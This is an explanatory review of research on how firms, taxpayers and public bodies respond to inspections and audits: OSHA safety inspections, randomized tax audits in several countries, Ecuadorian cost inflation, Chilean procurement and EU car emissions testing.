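A firm faced a higher penalty if OSHA cited the same standard again within three years. Recurrences rose somewhat in the first few years, mostly in health inspections, and then stayed fairly level. They did not jump once the three years were over, which suggests that the threat of a higher penalty did not matter much. Most plants seem to have kept most of their repairs, but a minority of standards remained hard to comply with or easy to neglect.

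### Weaker effects between 1979 and 1998

The evidence that the whole programme weakened comes from injury data. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced lost-workday injuries, which keep a worker at home or on restricted duties, by 19 percent in 1979–85, 11 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98.

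A working paper with the same title, Gray and Mendeloff (2002), gives 15, 8 and 1 percent. The paper's estimates vary with the statistical method:

| Reduction in injuries after an inspection with a penalty | 1979–85 | 1987–91 | 1992–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published article, 2005 | 19% | 11% | 1% |
| Working paper, main estimate | 15% | 8% | 1% |
| Working paper, four years of inspections combined into one variable | 19.2% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
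| Working paper, correcting for OSHA's choice of plants | 22% | 15% | 7% |

The published figures are close to the third row, so the article probably used a similar method. The last row corrects for the possibility that OSHA inspected plants where injuries were already getting worse. The correction raises all three estimates, and with it the effect shrinks by two-thirds but does not disappear. The 7 percent estimate is preliminary because this method needs complete injury data, which only 860 mostly large plants had for 1992–98.

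The decline in the effect of inspections in the 1990s probably did not happen because more plants had been through several inspections. Gray and Mendeloff considered this explanation, and the effect did shrink first at the largest plants, which OSHA visited most often. But most of the drop from repeated inspections comes in the first few visits, and OSHA had been inspecting for nearly a decade before their data begin. Large plants should therefore have gone through that drop before 1979.

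They tested several other explanations:

- Inspections had smaller effects at large plants, which made up more of the later sample. However, the effect also fell within nearly every group of plants, so the change in the sample can't explain much.
- From the mid-1980s, employers classified more and more injuries as restricted work instead of days away from work. Inspections had no measurable effect on restricted-work cases in any period, and their growth accounts for over a third of the decline. Why inspections did not prevent them is unknown.
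- Rising workers' compensation costs gave all employers a reason to prevent injuries, inspected or not. Injuries fell at least as much in categories that OSHA's standards hardly cover, such as overexertion, which fits this explanation.
- Stronger general deterrence could have shrunk the measured effect, but the number of inspections fell by more than a third by the 1990s, and total penalties fell as well.

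Gray and Mendeloff could not fully explain the decline. Their method measures only specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection on the inspected plant. The injury rate in manufacturing fell by about 25 percent during the 1990s, so the estimates could have shrunk because uninspected plants caught up with inspected ones. They could also have shrunk because managers had learned that fines were small and visits rare. Gray and Mendeloff could not distinguish between these explanations with their data, and they did not observe whether plants hid violations.

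The injury studies also do not show that the penalty itself reduced injuries. Gray and Scholz (1993), in *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, found a 22 percent fall in injuries after inspections with a penalty at 6,842 plants between 1979 and 1985, and no effect from other inspections. That resembles the large effect of fines on paper mills. But in the injury data, 95 to 99 percent of inspections with a penalty also involved a serious violation, and vice versa. Injuries may have fallen because the inspector found a dangerous machine and the plant repaired it. Many of the inspections without a penalty in the early 1980s ended after the inspector had looked at the plant's injury records, so the inspector could not have found a dangerous machine.

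### Who counts the injuries

Injury figures have an advantage over citations because they do not depend on how hard an inspector searches. But employers write the injury logs, so the logs are only partly independent of the inspection programme. In testimony to Congress, David Michaels, who headed OSHA under President Obama, cited an estimate that the national survey based on these logs captures between 40 and 70 percent of workplace injuries.

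Underreporting would matter less if it stayed constant, but inspections can change it. Suppose a plant has 20 injuries a year and records half of them. After an inspection, the true number falls by 9 percent, to 18.2, but the plant also keeps better records and now logs 55 percent of injuries. The log again shows ten injuries, so the inspection appears to have had no effect. But a plant that wants to avoid another inspection may record fewer injuries without preventing any.

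OSHA's policies have at different times discouraged and encouraged full reporting of injuries. For most of the period from 1981 to 1986, inspectors on programmed visits checked the injury log first and left if the plant's rate was below the manufacturing average, which rewarded plants for leaving injuries out. OSHA then imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor recordkeeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s, according to Levine's testimony to Congress (2012). Gray and Mendeloff considered both policies and concluded that neither explained the continued decline in the 1990s.

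Injury data also measure safety rather than compliance. Gray and Jones report that strains and overexertion, which OSHA's standards did not address, caused a quarter to a third of injuries that led to lost work time. A plant can therefore comply fully and still have many injuries, or break the rules and have few injuries in a given year.

### Randomly chosen inspections

California's own inspection programme randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matching each pair by industry, region and size. Random selection addresses the main weakness of the earlier studies because workplaces were not chosen for having unusually high or rising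 injuries.

Levine and colleagues measured injuries through workers' compensation claims. Employers and workers can also fail to report claims, but an inspection does not change the incentives to report them in the way it changes the incentives to fill in OSHA's log. Inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs. The reductions lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied, and they detected no loss of jobs or sales.

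This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety inspections in general had stopped working by the 1990s, but it does not refute Gray and Mendeloff's findings. The Californian firms had only one site each and averaged 34 employees, while more than half of the observations in Gray and Mendeloff's last period came from plants with at least 250 employees. Gray and Mendeloff also found larger effects at small plants. The two studies also used different injury records and examined different agencies.

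A later trial tested OSHA's federal programme between 2001 and 2010. The agency listed workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office could not visit all those on its list, software chose some at random. Inspectors arrived without warning. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction.

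The prespecified analysis gave a weaker result. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports a 3 percent reduction at workplaces chosen for inspection and 4 percent at those inspected (p = 0.07). These figures understate the effect because OSHA also inspected 24 percent of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. Dividing the 3 percent by the final difference in inspection rates, about 54 points, roughly corrects for this and gives a reduction of 5 to 6 percent. The 9 percent therefore seems to depend on other choices in the analysis as well.

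This trial also relied on employers' own injury reports. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could make employers report more or fewer injuries. They focused on injuries that kept workers at home, which employers report more accurately than minor ones. They also note that OSHA had checked a random sample of reports and found little misreporting. Even so, California's compensation claims are the better outcome measure.

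Neither trial randomised the number of visits. The federal trial also excluded workplaces that had received a comprehensive inspection in the previous two or three years. Together they provide good evidence that an occasional inspection can still reduce injuries after decades of enforcement, but they do not show what effect further visits in quick succession would have.

### Where to send the inspectors

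Ko and colleagues advise OSHA to prioritize first inspections over repeat ones and to lengthen the two-year gap between planned visits. Gray and Jones also suggest moving inspectors to plants that have never been inspected. This advice makes sense if repeat inspections have diminishing returns, because the same number of visits would find more to correct. If repeat inspections had lost their deterrent effect, OSHA would instead need to change its approach, for instance by varying the timing of visits, searching differently or raising fines.

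The advice has a limit, because the plants that had few violations at later visits still expected OSHA to return. If the agency announced that it would almost never inspect a plant twice, managers might neglect the precautions that cost money every month, such as training and maintenance, even if they left the machine guards in place. The 15 percent rise over five years does not measure this risk, since it comes from plants that could still expect another visit.

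A plant's inspection history is also only one guide to where an inspection would do the most good. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where their models predicted inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. On that evidence, inspecting a dangerous plant for the third time may prevent more injuries than inspecting a safe one for the first time.

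## How long taxpayers report more after an audit

Tax returns give a better view of how long an audit affects behavior than safety equipment does, because taxpayers decide every year how much to report and can go back to hiding income without spending anything. A plant that has installed a machine guard usually leaves it in place, whether or not the manager expects another inspector. Researchers in Britain, Norway and the United States have followed individual taxpayers for years after a single audit, but there is less evidence on firms, and it is less encouraging.

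### What random selection solves

Tax offices usually audit the returns that look most suspicious. This makes the effect of an audit hard to measure, as it is when OSHA returns to plants with many violations, because an income that has just dropped sharply may well recover even without an audit. If a tax office picks people at random, those it audits differ from the rest only by chance, so a lasting gap between the two groups' reports is the effect of the audit.

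Random selection also partly makes up for the lack of an independent measure of what taxpayers truly earned in later years. With thousands of people in each group, true incomes should be about equal on average. If the audited group reports more, its reports have probably become more accurate, unless the audit changed what people earned.

This advantage disappears when researchers split the audited group by whether the audit found errors. They don't know which unaudited taxpayers an auditor would have caught, so neither subgroup has a ready-made comparison group. Findings in this literature differ partly because researchers have tried to solve this problem in different ways.

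### Five years in Britain

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, used more than 53,000 returns that the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), selected at random for audit for the tax years 1998/99 to 2008/09. The programme covered people who file their own returns, about a third of British taxpayers, including the self-employed, landlords, company directors and many pensioners. HMRC told people it was auditing them but not that it had selected them at random. It lacked the staff to open about a third of the cases, so Advani and colleagues scaled up the difference between selected and unselected taxpayers to estimate the effect on those it did audit.

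The auditors found unpaid tax on 36 percent of the returns. Those who had underpaid owed an extra £2,314 on average, but most owed less than £1,000, and the 4 percent who owed more than £10,000 accounted for over 42 percent of the missing money. Averaged over all audits, the direct yield was about £830.

In later years, audited taxpayers reported more tax than the comparison group. The gap was statistically significant for five years and close to zero by the eighth. It peaked two years after the audited tax year because audits ended, on average, 14 months after the return was filed, and by then most people had filed at least one more return. The extra tax came to £1,230 over five years and £1,530 over eight. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) therefore attributes 60 to 65 percent of audit revenue to changes in reporting. HMRC could still target people in the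 comparison group, so these figures show what a random audit adds to ordinary enforcement.

The effect lasted much longer for some kinds of income than for others. Six years after its peak, the effect on reported pensions was still about 80 percent of the maximum. The effects on self-employment income and dividends had almost gone within three years. Advani and colleagues use this difference to choose between three explanations:

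- Taxpayers may have learned that penalties were heavier than they thought. The effect should then be permanent.
- They may have felt that HMRC was watching them more closely. The effect should then fade at the same rate for every kind of income.
- HMRC may have learned what they earned. The effect should then last longest for steady income, because a pensioner who suddenly reports half of last year's pension stands out, while a plumber who reports a bad year does not.

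The third explanation fits best. People with different kinds of income may also differ in other ways, so Advani and colleagues checked the result by looking at people with two kinds of income. The effect faded faster for the less steady kind in eight of ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, eight or more would come out that way by chance 5.5 percent of the time. But the ten pairs come from only five kinds of income, so they overlap and the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

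If people report more because of what HMRC learns from an audit, only those with errors on their returns should respond, because an audit of a correct return reveals nothing new. To test this, Advani and colleagues compared people HMRC had already audited with people it audited later with the same result. People with correct returns did not change their reporting, but even four years later, those with errors were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to report more tax than they had before the audit. People who had paid no penalty also responded.

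On this account, an audit raises the probability of detection for a few years, until HMRC's information about the taxpayer is out of date. The taxpayer need not fear another audit any more than before. However, the three explanations leave out honest mistakes. Someone who learns in an audit that a pension is taxable will report it correctly for as long as the pension lasts. Their reporting would follow much the same pattern as that of an evader whose evasion HMRC can now detect more easily.

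### Corrections without penalties in Norway

Honest mistakes are central to the Norwegian evidence. Most Norwegians receive a tax return that the tax office has already filled in from reports by employers, banks and others, and they only have to approve it. They can fill in some items themselves, such as "other deductions", which covers expenses like a home office or investment fees. In 2009, 2010 and 2011 the tax office randomly audited about a tenth of the people who claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner under this item.

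Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, followed 3,476 audited taxpayers and almost 27,000 unaudited ones. The auditors found misreported deductions in about 36 percent of cases. These taxpayers had to pay the tax, but fewer than 1 percent of those audited received a penalty. Taxpayers whose claims the auditors corrected reduced their deductions by 12 percent of the average claim in the first year after the audit and by 5 percent in the fifth. The published version of the paper reports improved compliance over six years.

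In Norway, taxpayers whose claims were correct did not detectably change how they reported afterward. But some of them never knew about the audit, because they had already sent in every document the tax office needed. The Norwegian result is therefore weaker evidence than the British one that a clean audit does not reduce later compliance.

Hebous and colleagues argue that at least part of the improvement came from learning the rules. The self-employed, whom researchers usually suspect of more evasion, made up 25 percent of people with correct claims but only 14 percent of those with incorrect ones. People with incorrect claims were also nine years younger on average and more often temporary migrant workers. These differences look more like signs of confusion than of fraud. But the effect more than halved within five years, and people who have understood a rule should not need reminding of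 it. In the published version, Hebous and colleagues accept that deterrence could also explain the results, mainly because people disliked being caught.

At American paper mills, by contrast, fines cut violations, but formal notices without fines had no detectable effect. The mills' managers presumably knew they were exceeding discharge limits. A correction alone gives someone who already knew the rule much less reason to change than it gives someone who didn't.

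Tax payments by Americans rose substantially in the years after an audit, but the effect was short-lived where no third party, such as an employer or a bank, reported the income to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) found this in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, a study of random IRS audits between 2006 and 2009. The effect also faded quickly for people with volatile incomes, as in Britain, and was smaller for sophisticated taxpayers. According to Advani and colleagues, the extra tax over five years again came to about 1.5 times the direct yield, even though the IRS had told people that it chose them at random.

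### Two ways an audit could backfire

Participants in laboratory experiments often report less income after an audit, a pattern called the bomb-crater effect. The name comes from soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. A taxpayer who reasons this way feels safe after an audit and reports less until the feeling wears off.

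A competing explanation is that people learn from an audit how good the auditor is. The firm in the first section gains 100 from a false report and faces an audit probability of 0.2 and a penalty of 1,200. Suppose it thinks the auditor is equally likely to be good, with a 0.8 chance of detecting a violation, or bad, with a 0.2 chance. The average chance of detection in an audit is then 0.5, so the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 120. This is more than the firm would gain from a false report, so it has reason to be honest.

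Suppose an employee has made a false report anyway. If the auditor misses it, the chance that the auditor is sharp falls from 50 to 20 percent by Bayes' rule. The firm now expects a detection probability of 0.32 and a penalty of about 77, so lying is profitable. If the auditor finds the false report, the chance that the auditor is sharp rises to 80 percent and the expected penalty rises to about 163. If there was nothing to find, the firm learns nothing from a clean result, because a sharp auditor and a dull one would both have found nothing.

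The two accounts therefore predict different changes in reporting after an audit:

| | Auditor found an error | Auditor missed an error | Report was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-crater effect | Less honest | Less honest | Less honest |
| Learning about the auditor's competence | More honest | Less honest | No change |

In Britain and Norway, people caught by auditors later reported more accurately, which the bomb-crater effect cannot explain. The effect may still have been present, but if so, something else outweighed it.

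The other two columns are harder to test because a tax office records both a missed error and a correct report as an audit with no change. Advani and colleagues looked for a fall in the amounts this combined group reported, because people who had got away with evasion might lose respect for HMRC, and found none. An earlier analysis of part of the same British data, by Gemmell and Ratto (2012), found that people with clean audits reported less afterwards, but it compared them with a control group in which many people would have failed an audit.

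### When the auditor finds nothing

The main field evidence that clean audits do harm comes from ordinary, risk-based audits in the United States. In *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019) matched 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 returns the IRS had audited with similar people from a pool of 6,922 whose returns it had not. The matching criteria included the IRS's risk score, past income and business profitability.

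| Change in reported taxable income | One year after the audit | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Audit raised the tax due | +64% | +44% |
| Audit did not raise the tax due | −15% | −21% |

For the two groups together, reported income was 12 to 16 percent higher after one year. After three years, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimates appear to be differences in logarithms. If so, the 64 percent figure is closer to 90 percent, and the falls are slightly smaller than stated.

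The fall after clean audits can be consistent with the British result. Suppose auditors catch three-quarters of evaders. If 40 of 100 people chosen at random evade tax, the auditors catch 30 and miss 10, so 10 of the 70 clean results, or 14 percent, are wrong. If 80 of 100 people chosen because they look suspicious evade tax, the auditors catch 60 and miss 20, so half of the 40 clean results are wrong. If only the evaders whom auditors miss become bolder, risk-based audits will show the fall more clearly than random ones.

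But the comparison group could also explain why reported income appeared to fall after clean audits. Beer and colleagues built a separate set of matches for each audit result, which is better than using one set for both, but they could not match on what an audit would have found because the IRS had never audited the matches. For example, two shopkeepers might each report $30,000. The audited one earned that much and has a clean audit, while the unaudited match earned $50,000. If trade then falls by a fifth, the honest shopkeeper reports $24,000, while the evader can go on reporting $30,000. The audit would then appear to have cut reported income by 20 percent. This bias is a real possibility because reported incomes fell steeply during the financial crisis, which followed these audits.

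A laboratory avoids the problem because the experimenter knows everyone's true income. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm gave 333 participants in Vienna a new income in each of 28 rounds. They varied the chance of an audit and the share of hidden income that an audit would find (30 to 100 percent). They then compared participants after an audit with others who had faced the same odds but had not been audited.

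An audit that found all the hidden income raised compliance in the next round by about 4 percentage points, while one that found none would have lowered it by about 5 points. The second figure has a p-value of 0.07 and is an extrapolation, since even the weakest audits found 30 percent. On these estimates, an audit had to find roughly half of the hidden income to raise compliance. Kasper and Alm cite early work by Feinstein (1991) that puts the average detection rate of senior tax examiners at about that level.

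The harm was concentrated among participants who had reported most of their income. An audit that found nothing would have lowered their compliance by about 7 points, but it made no detectable difference to those who had reported little. Audits did not make participants who had always been fully honest less honest, although the experiment included few of them. Kasper and Alm conclude that audits should cover the whole return instead of single items, and that lenient auditors may encourage evasion.

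However, the experiment does not confirm the explanation that people learn about the auditor's competence, because Kasper and Alm told participants before every round exactly how much an audit would find. They think participants judged the risk by how vividly they remembered being caught. The effect could be larger outside the laboratory, where taxpayers who get away with evasion can also learn how much audits miss.

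The experiment also complicates the trade-off between frequent and thorough audits. In the deterrence condition, an audit probability of 0.6 with a detection probability of 0.3 is as good as 0.3 with 0.6. Before an audit, participants responded only to the product of the two probabilities. After an audit, the combination also mattered, because weak audits left people slightly less honest and thorough ones left them slightly more honest.

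Beer and colleagues' 2025 comparison of face-to-face and postal audits cites average costs of $6,418 and $564, so the IRS could run eleven postal audits for the price of one face-to-face audit. Face-to-face audits that began before the taxpayer had filed the next return raised reported tax by 42 percent over the following two years, while postal audits that began that early lowered it slightly. In a survey, most people who had received a postal audit said the IRS had not audited them.

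### Why the laboratory is gloomier than the field

Kasper and Alm found no overall fall in reporting after an audit, but several earlier experiments did, and field studies mostly find a rise. Kasper and Rablen give three reasons for the difference. The standard experiment announces every probability, so neither side learns anything from an audit. It also selects people for audit at random, which encourages superstition about when the next audit will come, whereas real taxpayers believe they can lower the risk by reporting more. Finally, about 65 percent of reports in such experiments declare either all income or none, so many participants can change their reporting in only one direction.

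The last point matters more than researchers had recognised, because an experiment that audits at random will audit many people who are already fully honest, whereas tax offices mostly audit people who could report more. When Kasper and Rablen removed the affected observations, the result for the group that did not know the exact audit rate changed from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 13.8. The result for the group in which the lowest reporters were audited did not change, because everyone audited there had been underreporting.

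Perceived audit risk still fell after an audit in the corrected data, so the bomb-crater effect is probably a real error of judgement. But it seems too small to dominate once people can learn from an audit and have room to respond. A regulator of individuals has more reason to worry about audits that miss violations than about this effect.

### Firms

DeBacker, Heim, Tran and Yuskavage also studied US corporations in a 2015 article. According to Hebous and colleagues' summary, the corporations cut their tax payments immediately after an audit and then gradually raised them. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern among individual British taxpayers, whose reported tax rose soon after the audit and then gradually fell back.

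A company that expected a quiet period after an audit would behave this way, taking more risks at first and fewer as the next audit approached. This resembles the bomb-crater effect, but the company is mistaken only if there is no quiet period. OSHA did leave plants out of its random draw for two years after a full inspection, and a company that had noticed a similar practice at the IRS would be right to feel safe. Companies could also have learned from the audit which of their tax positions the IRS would accept and used those more. Some of the fall may not be misreporting, since much corporate tax planning is lawful or at least arguable.

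Studies of firms elsewhere disagree. Kasper and Alm cite Best, Shah and Waseem (2021), who found that audits had no effect on firms' later compliance with value-added tax in Pakistan. They also cite Bergman and Nevarez (2006), who found that audits for the same tax in Argentina and Chile lowered later compliance among taxpayers caught cheating. The bomb-crater effect would predict this, whereas learning that the auditor is competent should have made these taxpayers more honest. They may also have found the penalty milder than they had feared, or tried to win back what they had paid. Kotsogiannis and colleagues (2021) found that thorough face-to-face audits of corporations raised later compliance, while lighter desk audits tended to lower it. This result is closer to that of the Vienna experiment.

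The British effect may be weaker in companies. The effect depends on the tax authority using last year's true figure to judge this year's report, and a company's profit usually varies more like a plumber's income than a pension. A company with a tax department also makes fewer honest mistakes for an audit to correct, and sophisticated taxpayers of this kind responded least in the American random audits. Companies also have more lines on their returns to adjust, and firms in Ecuador responded to corrections of their revenue by reporting higher costs. However, a company leaves more records with banks, customers and suppliers for the auditor to check. The five-year figure from Britain comes from individuals, and the corporate evidence gives no good reason to extend it to large firms.

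### One audit is not a series

Nearly all of these studies follow people after a single audit. HMRC randomly audits only one in 2,500 taxpayers a year, so Advani and colleagues had far too few repeat audits to study. Beer and colleagues dropped anyone the IRS had audited more than once between the tax years 2005 and 2009, to isolate the effect of one audit. Kasper and Rablen left out rounds that followed two or more audits in a row, because there were too few to tell whether a second audit works differently from a first. The studies therefore measure how fast the effect of one audit decays, but not whether a fifth audit deters as well as the first.

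Because the effect of an audit fades, Advani and colleagues suggest that HMRC might re-audit people with self-employment income or dividends after about four years, and wait longer for pensioners. This makes sense if audits work by giving HMRC information, since a second audit would update it. But if the first audit worked by teaching people the rules, as Hebous and colleagues partly believe, most of them would already know the rules by the second. And if HMRC returned every four years without fail, self-employed people would eventually learn when to expect an audit.

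The exception is Kasper and Alm's experiment, in which every participant had at least seven audits and some had as many as 19. The gap between responses to thorough and weak audits did not appear to shrink over the first seven, although Kasper and Alm judged this from a graph, without a formal test. Each audit affected only the next round, which they suspect was because audits were so frequent. Participants also knew the odds and strength of every audit from the start, so by the seventh they had learned nothing about the auditor that they could exploit.

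## Reports fitted to a known check in taxation, public purchasing and car testing

When a regulator can check only some items, a firm that knows which ones can comply on those and make up the loss on others. Chilean fish sellers did this when they moved hake from the counter to a cooler. Companies and public bodies can do it in their ordinary paperwork, where it is harder to distinguish from honest compliance.

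### Higher revenue and higher costs in Ecuador

Companies in Ecuador pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. When a company claims back value-added tax, it lists what it bought from each supplier. The tax authority, the SRI, can use these lists, along with records of card payments, exports and bank interest, to work out the minimum revenue a supplier must have had. Actual revenue may be higher, because cash sales to consumers usually leave no such record. Third-party records of costs are incomplete too, so the SRI can't tell without a full audit whether an extra cost on a return is real.

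*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied the first large-scale use of these records. In 2011 and 2012 the SRI emailed almost 8,000 companies whose returns for 2008, 2009 or 2010 reported less revenue than the records showed, and asked them to file an amended return. Those years were already over, so any change in a return had to come from reporting rather than from the company's business. Companies that got no email almost never amended an old return, so the researchers could compare each company's amended return with its earlier one.

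Most companies did not amend their returns. Within about three months, 19 percent had amended for 2008, 11 percent for 2009 and 16 percent for 2010. Some emails never arrived, but the companies also had little to fear. Under Ecuadorian law, the SRI could prosecute a company for ignoring the request only if it had delivered a written notice by hand. It could not afford to do that thousands of times, so the penalty in the deterrence condition was close to zero even though detection was certain.

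The emails about 2008 did not state the size of the discrepancy, and companies that amended their returns raised their declared revenue by 36 cents for each missing dollar. Later emails gave the SRI's figure, and companies that amended after receiving them added 93 cents per dollar. More than a third of these companies declared exactly the amount in the email. Since the records show only minimum revenue, the SRI had in effect told them the lowest figure it would accept.

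In all three rounds, companies that raised their declared revenue also raised their declared costs, by an average of 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. To illustrate the effect on a tax bill, a sample email lists declared revenue of $190,500 and third-party revenue of $255,300. Suppose the company had declared costs of $180,500. Companies distribute 15 percent of profit to their employees and pay 25 percent tax on the rest, so the tax is 21.25 percent of profit.

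| | Original return | Revenue corrected, costs unchanged | Revenue corrected, costs raised by 96 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,500 | $180,500 | $242,708 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $74,800 | $12,592 |
| Tax | $2,125 | $15,895 | $2,676 |

The correction brings in $551 instead of $13,770. The company's profit margin also stays at about 5 percent, and SRI staff told the researchers that they pay close attention to the margin when choosing whom to audit. If the companies that amended their 2009 and 2010 returns had matched the SRI's revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed about $23 million more, whereas the whole campaign raised about $2 million.

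Some of the added costs may have been real. A company that wants to look small has a reason to leave out both sales and expenses, and 5 percent of returns with tax to pay declared lower costs than third parties had reported. An amended return that restores both is more accurate, even if the tax hardly changes. Carrillo and colleagues doubt that forgetfulness explains much of the added cost. More than a quarter of the companies contacted had declared no revenue, and companies most often listed the extra costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which outsiders find hard to verify. This is good evidence that companies chose their costs to fit the new revenue, but it doesn't show what share of the costs they invented.

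The study covers one request about old returns, so it provides little evidence of how companies respond when the same check is repeated. Carrillo and colleagues have only suggestive evidence that the companies declared both higher revenue and higher costs in later years. If they did, the SRI would find fewer discrepancies in its next comparison but collect little more tax.

### Why auctions had more recorded faults in Chile

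Public bodies in Chile mostly buy through an online platform. They can hold an auction open to any qualified supplier, or contract directly with a supplier they choose if they can give one of 21 permitted reasons, such as an emergency. They can also order common goods from a central list. By 2011 the government was pressing them to hold more auctions, which attract competition and give losing bidders a reason to report irregularities. The national comptroller audits purchases to check that they follow the rules.

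Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found in *Distortion by Audit* that these audits pushed public bodies away from auctions. They used a score that helped the comptroller decide which medium-risk bodies to audit in 2011 and 2012. The score reflected size and complexity, and fixed cutoffs divided the bodies into three groups. The comptroller was about 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to audit bodies just above a cutoff than those just below.

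Bodies just above a cutoff should otherwise resemble those just below it. None could have arranged to be on the side with fewer audits, because the comptroller kept the score secret and set the cutoffs only after calculating it. A jump in purchasing behaviour at the cutoff therefore probably results from the extra audits. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

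Above the cutoff, the share of spending going through auctions was 7 to 9 percentage points lower, and the share going to direct contracts was 6 to 8 points higher. More than half of the additional direct contracts cited an emergency, which an auditor can rarely disprove afterwards. The result surprised the comptroller's leadership, who had expected audits to encourage auctions if they had any effect.

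These figures understate the effect of an actual audit, because the comptroller audited only some of the bodies above the cutoff. Adjusting for this implies that an audit cut the auction share by 38 to 49 percentage points. Gerardino and colleagues consider this estimate very large and advise against relying on it. Their test of how strongly the cutoff predicts audits gives a statistic between 5 and 7, but a reliable estimate would need about 16. The direction of the effect is much more credible than its size. The published article, *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024), reports the same shift away from auctions.

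One possible explanation is that the comptroller's checklist has 53 possible checks for auctions and between four and seven for direct contracts. To see what this meant in practice, the comptroller carried out extra audits in 2015 and recorded every check on 105 contracts at 18 public bodies.

| Average for each contract | Auction | Direct contract |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 51 | 19 |
| Recorded faults | 4.5 | 1.8 |
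| Chance of a formal investigation | 24% | 12% |

The auditors recorded about nine faults per 100 checks under both procedures, so officials who ran auctions were no more careless at any one step. Auctions had more recorded faults because they had more steps to check. The difference in the number of checks hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the product and contract size. About 90 percent of the difference came from the stage at which officials choose the supplier, where the two procedures differ most.

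An official who learns this from an audit can reduce recorded faults without taking more care. If a public body moves ten contracts from auctions to direct purchases, auditors should expect to record 18 faults instead of 45. The fall would look like better compliance, even though the purchases had become less competitive.

Above the cutoff, public bodies bought more from small, local and existing suppliers, and less through auctions with more than three bidders. Prices appeared to rise by 10 to 15 percent, but only for products with comparable units whose purchases shifted heavily away from auctions. Products with comparable units made up about 2 percent of spending, so the estimate is weak evidence about prices for the rest.

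Faults on a checklist could change how officials buy even though formal punishment was rare. In a later survey, 213 procurement officers described other consequences, including reprimands, extra work and damage to their careers. Seventy-three percent said a recorded fault would be at least as bad for them as a 5 percent pay cut. Only 27 percent of those invited took part, though they resembled the rest in experience and sex.

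The survey and the audit records also provide evidence against two other explanations. The comptroller was no less likely to return the year after an audit, and only about 4 percent of officials thought the contracts they signed during an audit year were safer, so they were probably not taking advantage of a quiet period after an audit. The median officer spent five hours on an audit, so officials were probably not too busy to run auctions.

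The effect halved in the second year. The distortion may have spread to the comparison bodies, since the comptroller audited many of them the year after and 80 percent of officers said they learned about audits from other public bodies. Comparing the two groups would miss that spread. Other possible reasons are that staff changed jobs or that officials expected the comptroller to revise the checklist. The data don't show which explanation is right.

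Unlike a company that invents costs, these officials may have had nothing to hide. A direct contract is legal when the reason for it is genuine, and choosing one is a sensible way to avoid making honest mistakes in an auction. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors check only a sample of the steps in each auction, look harder at the reasons given for direct contracts, or audit the bodies that use them most. If auditors check fewer steps, they will miss some faults in auctions.

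### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union adopted its first carbon dioxide (CO2) limits for new cars in 2009. Each manufacturer must keep the average emissions of the cars it sells in a year below a target, and emissions are measured in laboratory tests of each model before it goes on sale. The test used until 2017, the New European Driving Cycle, dated from the early 1990s, according to CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim*.

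Testing cars on a fixed, published driving cycle makes their results comparable, but it also lets engineers tune a car for the speeds and conditions in the test, much as AI developers know which questions to expect from a reused benchmark. If a change reduces fuel use in the test but not on a motorway, the manufacturer still gets full credit for the reduction.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracks the gap using fuel records that German drivers enter on a website, Spritmonitor.de. The gap is the percentage by which emissions on the road exceeded the official value. The table combines figures from two ICCT reports, both titled *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024) cover the change to a new test, and Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) add data from meters inside the cars.

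| Year of car | Laboratory test | Source of road data | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' records | 4% | |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' records | about 37% | |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' records | 32.7% | |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' records | 7.7% | |
| 2021 | New | On-board meters | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | New | Drivers' records | 14.1% | |
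| 2022 | New | On-board meters | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% | 401% |

The growth of the gap between official and on-road emissions is stronger evidence that manufacturers fitted their cars to the test than the gap itself, which could arise because no laboratory can reproduce all the ways people drive. Between 2009 and 2022, average official emissions in the Spritmonitor sample fell by about a fifth, from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre, with the later figure converted to the old test by Dornoff and colleagues. Average emissions on the road fell by 6 percent, from 172 to 162 grams.

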